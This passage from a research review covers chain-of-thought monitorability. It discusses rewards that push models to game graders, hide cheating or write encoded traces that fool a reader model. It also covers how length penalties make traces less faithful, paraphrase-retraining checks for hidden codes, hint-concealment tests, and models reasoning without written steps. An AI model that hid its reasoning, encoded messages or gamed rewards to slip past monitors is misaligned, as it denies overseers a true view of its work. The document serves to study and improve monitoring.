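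Deleting the copied passages changed the reader's accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so the reader didn't depend on them. The Lean model seems to have used its trace partly for drafting. The copied text typically began 58% of the way through the trace, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of traces, versus 0.5% for the comparison model. The test doesn't show how much of the reward the model earned by copying.

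Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' stress test on gpt-oss-120b is less reassuring than they suggest. They trained the model on graduate-level science questions, in some runs with a prompt explaining that predictable answers earn more reward. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice was 3.8% with an ordinary prompt and 55.1% with the explanation, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. They stress that the model openly discussed gaming the reward in only about 1% of traces, but a model can repeat its answer to earn the reward without saying so.

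Private codes are a more basic problem, because the training program computes the reward from the model's own probabilities. A code that only the model understands scores as well as plain English. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model solved simple equations and earned a bonus when the reader thought its trace would lead to a wrong answer. Without the information reward, it left out steps, fooled the reader almost every time and got about 60% of the equations right. With it, the five runs went three ways:

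- One model stopped trying to fool the reader and solved nearly everything in readable steps.
- Three wrote traces with mistakes that they ignored when giving the answer, which partly fooled the reader.
- One wrote heavily encoded traces. It had the highest information estimate of all, but it failed at the equations.

The paper suggests computing the reward with another model's probabilities, which would remove the advantage of a private code, but doesn't test this.

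Trace length is not an easy substitute for the information reward. On the coding task, the longest traces came from models that were hiding their cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models rewarded for longer traces wrote more than models rewarded for mutual information but were harder to monitor in several environments. In one experiment with the length reward, 179 of 800 responses never finished after 50 training steps. On coding problems, the model padded its traces with copies of the program.

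### Rewards for short traces

Developers usually want shorter traces because every token costs money. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become less revealing. OpenAI also found that models with longer traces were easier to monitor.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the concern on two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on competition maths with three kinds of pressure on response length: cutting responses off at a fixed length, naming a target length in the prompt, and rewarding responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They then gave the models 150 medical questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a line saying that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option. Another model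 judged from the traces whether the hint had influenced the answer.

Training with the strictest length target, 512 tokens, made Qwen3-8B's traces much less revealing. Among responses that gave the hinted answer, the share whose traces seemed to ignore the hint rose from 6% to 40%. The two kinds of hint were no less effective after training, raising the probability of the wrong option by 39 and 38 percentage points, compared with 33 and 37 before.

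The share of Qwen3-4B traces that mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A test that only counts mentions would pass these traces, although they no longer give the hint as a reason for the answer. The reader's overall score, which combines how well it identifies influenced and uninfluenced answers, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

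Milder pressure did much less harm, usually lowering the score by 0.1 or less. In another test, the models gave advice to users whose opinions they could see, and the score never fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The short traces still began by summarising the user's views, and one sentence is enough to reveal that kind of influence.

The damage depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B under the strictest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with the fixed cutoff, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Requiring a minimum trace length would therefore not protect a reader.

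Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace for one question helps another model predict the answer to a similar one. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the original Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77.8% and 68.3%, which gives 0.30. Training for short traces lowered this measure significantly in 11 of 15 cases. The fall correlated more strongly with the change in how consistently the model answered the same question (0.87) than with the change in trace length (0.46).

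In one task, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from a patient's records. Originally it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for nearly everyone else, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, it also answered yes about half the time for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of the time for those with normal ones. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. No trace can fully predict answers that vary from one attempt to the next, so a fall in this measure doesn't necessarily mean the shorter traces left something out.

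## Checks on released models

Developers and outside testers have examined the reasoning traces of released models, but hardly any of their checks use entropy or compression. They retrain models on altered traces, plant hints, have other models read the traces, or measure what a model can do without writing a trace. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, not the perplexity of its traces, helps predict this last ability.

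### Retraining on paraphrased traces

Anthropic's check for hidden codes assumes that paraphrasing destroys any code carried by the wording. A model might, for example, store a 1 by writing a bulleted list and a 0 by writing a numbered one, then use that bit later in its reasoning. Paraphrasing each paragraph as the model writes it can test for such a code, but the model may do worse simply because the text no longer looks like its own. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, found that asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

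Roger therefore paraphrased the traces first and trained a model on them afterwards:

1. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied 10,000 traces that solved maths problems correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each trace, following rules that standardised the format.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before it learned to write such traces) on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
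4. Both copies then solved problems from MATH.

If the original wording carried a code that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should be less accurate. The two copies were almost equally accurate, which suggests that the model made no significant use of such a code to solve these problems.

Roger also trained one copy to answer after an empty trace and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the traces were useful for their content and not only for the extra computing time. A code in them could therefore have affected the answers.

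In April 2026, Anthropic reported a repeat of the check in its system card (a document describing a developer's tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. This time it used 9,000 maths traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the paraphrases. The copies trained on original and paraphrased traces again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths traces.

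The check takes so much computing that Anthropic ran it on traces from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects a similar result for the final version, because most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and a code would probably develop gradually. The system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list tests of how well the models can control what their traces reveal, but neither lists a section on encoded content.

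### Why the retraining result is hard to interpret

A drop in accuracy would not prove that the traces contained a code, because paraphrasing can also damage the reasoning. In one of Roger's examples, Claude correctly worked out that csc 330° is −2 and then wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase replaced "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong", which was false. A copy trained on such paraphrases learned to reject correct results. It gave the correct sine and cosine of 330°, said they were wrong, and then argued that the cosine should be negative.

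Paraphrases may also be harder for the base model to learn from if they are in a style it has rarely seen. When Roger had the traces paraphrased in separate pieces, which made their style less consistent, accuracy was slightly lower.

These problems would all make the paraphrased traces look worse, so they can't explain why the two copies did equally well. But a code could be present without causing a difference, for at least three reasons.

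A hidden code may survive paraphrasing. If a model stores a bit by considering option B before option A, a careful paraphraser will keep the order and so preserve the bit. Anwar and colleagues list this as the main weakness of the paraphrase check. Unlike a statistical test, the check can in principle find a perfectly secure code, because it tests what the text does for the model. The steganographic gap could detect both codes that survive paraphrasing and perfectly secure ones, but it needs a well-matched comparison reader.

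A paraphrase may also remove only part of a code. If it removes a fifth of the code and accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, removing the whole code could lower accuracy by 5 points, assuming the loss is proportional. Even a small drop therefore deserves attention when the paraphrases stay close to the originals.

The second possibility is that the base model never learns the code. It might learn to imitate the lists in the original traces without learning to use them as stored bits. Neither copy would then benefit from the code, so they would be equally accurate. Comparing the copy trained on the original traces with the model that wrote them helps to check this. If the copy does much worse, it may have failed to learn something important.

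Roger's third possibility is that a code helped the original model learn during reinforcement learning, but another model doesn't need the code if it can learn from the finished solutions. Roger thinks good performance from the paraphrases would still be surprising in that case.

Deleting words at random gave even less clear results. Removing 5% of the words from the traces lowered a smaller base model's accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it a lot. The drop did not differ significantly between original and paraphrased traces, so it probably had little to do with a code in the wording.

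Both main experiments used only maths. A model could conceivably write plain traces for maths and encoded ones for other tasks, such as long projects that involve using tools.

### Strange wording in o3's traces

Schoen and colleagues (2025) published a passage containing the unusual wording in the traces of OpenAI's o3. Anwar and colleagues count that work among the early signs that language models can hide information, but they also cite Biddulph (2025) for the view that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. This is plausible because reinforcement learning usually rewards the answer and not the wording of the trace, so strange wording can persist as long as it doesn't lead to wrong answers.

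A made-up example shows why perplexity can't settle the dispute. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens averaging 1 bit each, for a perplexity of 2, and "but" appears in it ten times. Suppose also that a model always writes some odd word instead of "but", and that the scoring model gives the odd word a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits. The total rises from 100 bits to 210 and the perplexity from 2 to about 4.3, even though the odd word conveys nothing more than "but" would.

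If the model instead used "but" for a 0 and the odd word for a 1, it could store ten bits in the passage. With five of each, the total would be 155 bits and the perplexity about 2.9, which is lower than for the passage with the harmless habit. A code that used two ordinary words might not raise the perplexity at all.

The probabilities of the model that wrote the passage would help to recognise an odd word as a habit, since the word would be as predictable to that model as "but" is to others. They would not show whether the model used the choice between two words to store information. Testing that would require changing the words and seeing whether the answer changes, while allowing for the chance that unfamiliar wording alone affects the answer. Outsiders can't run the retraining check on o3 because they don't have its base model.

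Traces can also become harder to read without any sign that they contain a code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser" than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. Such text could easily have a higher perplexity under an older scoring model.

### Hints that require written working

The hint tests described at the start used hints that a model can understand at once, so it has little need to write about them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, used hints that the model must work out.

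METR first repeated Anthropic's version of the hint test and found that lucky guesses could distort it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 multiple-choice science questions wrong. On a second attempt with no hint, it got 16 of those 52 right. If the second attempt had included a hint, the test would have counted those 16 answers as uses of the hint and marked their traces unfaithful for not mentioning it.

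To make guessing impractical, METR collected 199 difficult maths problems whose answers are positive whole numbers. For each model, it kept only the problems the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

METR wrote 131 hints. Some simply gave the answer, while others required calculation, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR showed the model each hint without the maths problem and made it answer immediately. If the model was right no more than 1% of the time, METR classed the hint as requiring a written trace. It kept only hints that the model could work out at least 95% of the time when allowed to write.

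The three models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often ignored the hints and kept trying to solve the problem, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the hints.

METR also relaxed the definition of a faithful trace to include any trace that either shows all the main steps or mentions the hint. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the trace describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This trace counts as faithful because it shows every step of the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from.

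Among 21,272 traces with hints that required written working, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful by this definition, and it was not sure about those. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints. The low count also depends on the judgments of OpenAI's o3. METR checked by hand the traces that o3 called unfaithful, but this would not catch any that o3 missed.

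In a separate test, o3 was given the maths problem, the trace and the answer, but not the hint, and had to judge whether a model had used one. It identified 99.3% of the traces that used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for hints so simple that the models needed no trace, it identified 99% on average. A trace can reveal that a hint was used without mentioning it, for instance by abandoning a hard problem and suddenly producing the right number.

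These detection rates may be too optimistic. The traces without hints came from easier problems, which the models could solve, so o3's results may partly reflect difficulty. If only 1% of traces used a hint, about four in five of the traces o3 flagged would not have used one.

Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models conceal their use of hints. They made the traces less faithful for easy hints but not for hard ones, and o3 still detected the hints because the traces looked so odd. This doesn't contradict the lesson from o3's own strange wording, because the odd text in METR's test showed that the model wasn't solving the problem in the normal way, not that the text contained a code.

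METR argues that people should treat a trace as a tool the model works with rather than a report on its thinking. If a model can't do a task without the trace, the work has to pass through it in some form. Complicated plans, such as sabotaging a program without being noticed, are therefore more likely to appear in a trace than simple biases, such as favouring one group of job applicants. This is the same argument as the one about opaque serial depth, tested on real models. It depends on what a model can do without writing, and METR warned that models might eventually stop needing traces for such tasks.

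### Reasoning without written steps

By the end of 2026, models needed written steps for far fewer problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

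The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives figures from the findings in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. (The times are estimates of difficulty, not how long the models took.)

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

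OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects reasoning without a written trace to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Base models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace. One plausible explanation is that ordinary text often skips steps. If a textbook gives a problem followed immediately by the answer, a model can predict the answer well only by remembering it or working it out internally.

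draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also argues that the two are strongly correlated, and calls on developers to publish both figures for their models. A correlation doesn't make perplexity the only cause. OpenAI found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a trace too, and draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. This would let it do more consecutive steps of computation before writing each token.

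OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can help a model control what its trace contains. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve.

No measure of a trace can score steps that the model never wrote. Suppose two models receive the 100 coin instructions and each writes only "heads", but one combined the instructions internally and the other recalled the answer. Their traces have the same compressed size and, if both models gave the word a probability near 1, nearly the same surprisal. Forced answering would show that both had the answer before writing, but not how they got it. The retraining check wouldn't help either, because a paraphraser can change only the written text. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the Mythos Preview card, noting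 that although the model probably doesn't use a code, it may not always write down what a monitor needs to know.

METR's result therefore may not hold for newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use some hints only by writing out the calculation, but GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve the same hints without writing it out, so its trace would not have to show the work. Testers would have to measure again, for each new model, which tasks still require a trace.
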